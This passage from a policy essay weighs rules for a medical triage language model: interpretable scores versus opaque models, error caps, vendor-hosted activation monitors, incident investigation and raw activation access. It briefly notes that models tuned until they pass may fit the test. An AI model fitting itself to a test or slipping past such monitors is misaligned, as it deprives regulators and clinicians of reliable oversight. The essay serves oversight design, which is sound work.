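Rudin would avoid much of the argument over access by using models that people can understand. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a second model that approximates the first. If it matches the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and nobody knows which those are.

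One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

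Rudin doesn't extend the ban to every use of language models. In the Senate statement, Rudin limits it to data that would fit in a spreadsheet and uncertain outcomes, allows exceptions where people can easily check the result, and acknowledges that generating language benefits from very complex models. In AIhub's 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

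Much of the information used in triage would fit in a spreadsheet, though. The language model could turn the nurse's note into a checklist of age, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms for the nurse to correct, and a simple points score would then set the urgency. Neurologists already use such a score, 2HELPS2B, to estimate seizure risk in critically ill patients. If a score did as well as the assistant on the same cases, the hospital would have little reason to let a language model set the urgency. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the manufacturer to run that comparison, which would cost far less than most of the rules below.

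Rudin's criticism applies only partly to an error monitor, because the monitor doesn't claim to explain the model. But the monitor still leaves staff with two opaque models to troubleshoot, a problem Rudin warns about with explanations.

### Five rules for the triage assistant

| Rule | Main benefit | Main cost | Enforceability | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Buyers can compare products | Paperwork | Easy to check that a statement exists, harder to check that it is true | Whether buyers act on it |
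| Required error detection, by any method | Fewer missed emergencies | Thousands of cases for clinicians to review | Good, since a regulator can repeat the test through an API | Which limits improve patients' outcomes |
| Vendor must offer a hosted monitor | Perhaps 4 to 8 more of every 100 errors caught | Building a monitor and retesting it after each update | Requires legal power over vendors | A probe against a trained text checker on a leading model |
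| Regulator access after incidents | Finding the cause and preventing a repeat | Keeping records and old model versions | Good if the law also requires the records | Whether activations help investigators |
| Continuous access to raw activations | Outsiders can build their own monitors | Risks to privacy and trade secrets, and large data transfers | Regulators would have to police every recipient's security | Any gain over a hosted monitor |

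**Requiring only disclosure** would let a manufacturer choose a vendor that supports monitoring, but it would not by itself protect the woman with jaw pain. If the vendor disclosed the information only to the FDA, as in the confidential files the agency is considering, buyers could not compare products.

**Required error detection** rewards results, but with the wrong measure, a monitor can fail because the assistant improved. Suppose the assistant makes 200 dangerous errors in 10,000 consultations and the rule is that a monitor must catch 75 percent of them. The monitor catches 160, or 80 percent, and passes. An update then eliminates 100 of the errors that the monitor used to catch. The monitor now catches 60 of the remaining 100 and fails, even though the assistant makes half as many dangerous errors and the number undetected is still 40.

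A better rule would cap errors and false alarms, for example at 40 undetected errors and 500 false alarms per 10,000 consultations. The manufacturer could meet it with a better model, a text checker, a probe or a simple score. The regulator would need fresh test cases each time, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may fit it to the test, as Stanovsky and colleagues warn. At three minutes a case, clinicians would need 500 hours to review 10,000 consultations, so small manufacturers might have to share that work.

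**A duty to offer a hosted monitor** would be hard to invoke if manufacturers had to prove they needed one. The EU's AI Act entitles a manufacturer to the technical access it needs to comply, but to prove that it needs a probe, the manufacturer would have to compare the probe with a text checker, which requires that access. Regulators could instead put the burden of proof on the vendor, as Cen and Alur's analysis suggests. The vendor would have to offer a monitor for high-risk medical uses unless it showed, on the manufacturer's labeled cases, that a probe added almost nothing to a text checker. The vendor already has the activations, so it can run the comparison with fairly little effort. Regulators would still have to cap undetected errors, or the vendor could offer a useless monitor. Limiting the duty to vendors that knowingly supply medical devices would give other vendors less reason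 to object, though some might respond by banning medical use.

**After an incident**, investigators may need the old model more than its activations. They could edit a prompt and rerun it, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their experiments. For example, an investigator could change "jaw pain" to "chest pain" to see whether the answer became "urgent". This requires the original model version and the exact prompt, but no access to the model's internals. Storing the prompts would cost little, but keeping each old version working would cost more.

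**Continuous access to raw activations** would remove the need to trust a vendor's monitor. Charnock and colleagues associate full internal access with the most accurate evaluations and the greatest security risk. But if auditors can work without exporting activations, so can a hospital that needs only one score per answer.

### How the choice changes with autonomy and harm

The value of a better monitor depends on who else might notice the error. Suppose an AI medical assistant makes 200 dangerous errors. A nurse would independently catch 60 percent of them, while a patient using the same software at home would catch 10 percent. The software could then use either a text checker, which catches 74 percent of the remaining errors, or an activation monitor, which catches 80 percent with the same number of false alarms. It holds each flagged case until a clinician has looked at it.

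| Who sees the suggestion first | Errors that person misses | Left after a text checker | Left after an activation monitor | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 80 | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| A patient at home | 180 | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| Nobody | 200 | 52 | 40 | 12 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume people and monitors miss different errors, but a case that misleads the nurse may well also mislead the monitor. Still, the gain more than doubles when no clinician sees the suggestion first. The FDA's discussion paper likewise suggests that software for patients may need stronger safeguards, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

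The severity of possible harm matters at least as much as autonomy. For software that prescribes acne creams by itself, catching 12 more errors in 10,000 would mostly prevent rashes, so disclosure and regular checks of a sample should be enough. The triage assistant advises a nurse but can contribute to a death, so regulators should cap its undetected errors and require retention of the records and model versions an investigator would need. If patients used it at home, the cap should be lower, and the case for requiring the vendor to offer a monitor would be stronger.

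The case for requiring a hosted monitor would be strongest for software that ordered clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke without human approval, since these drugs can cause fatal bleeding. But in the example, the better monitor would still miss 40 dangerous errors in 10,000. A regulator that found this unacceptable should require a doctor to approve each order, whether or not the vendor provides a monitor.
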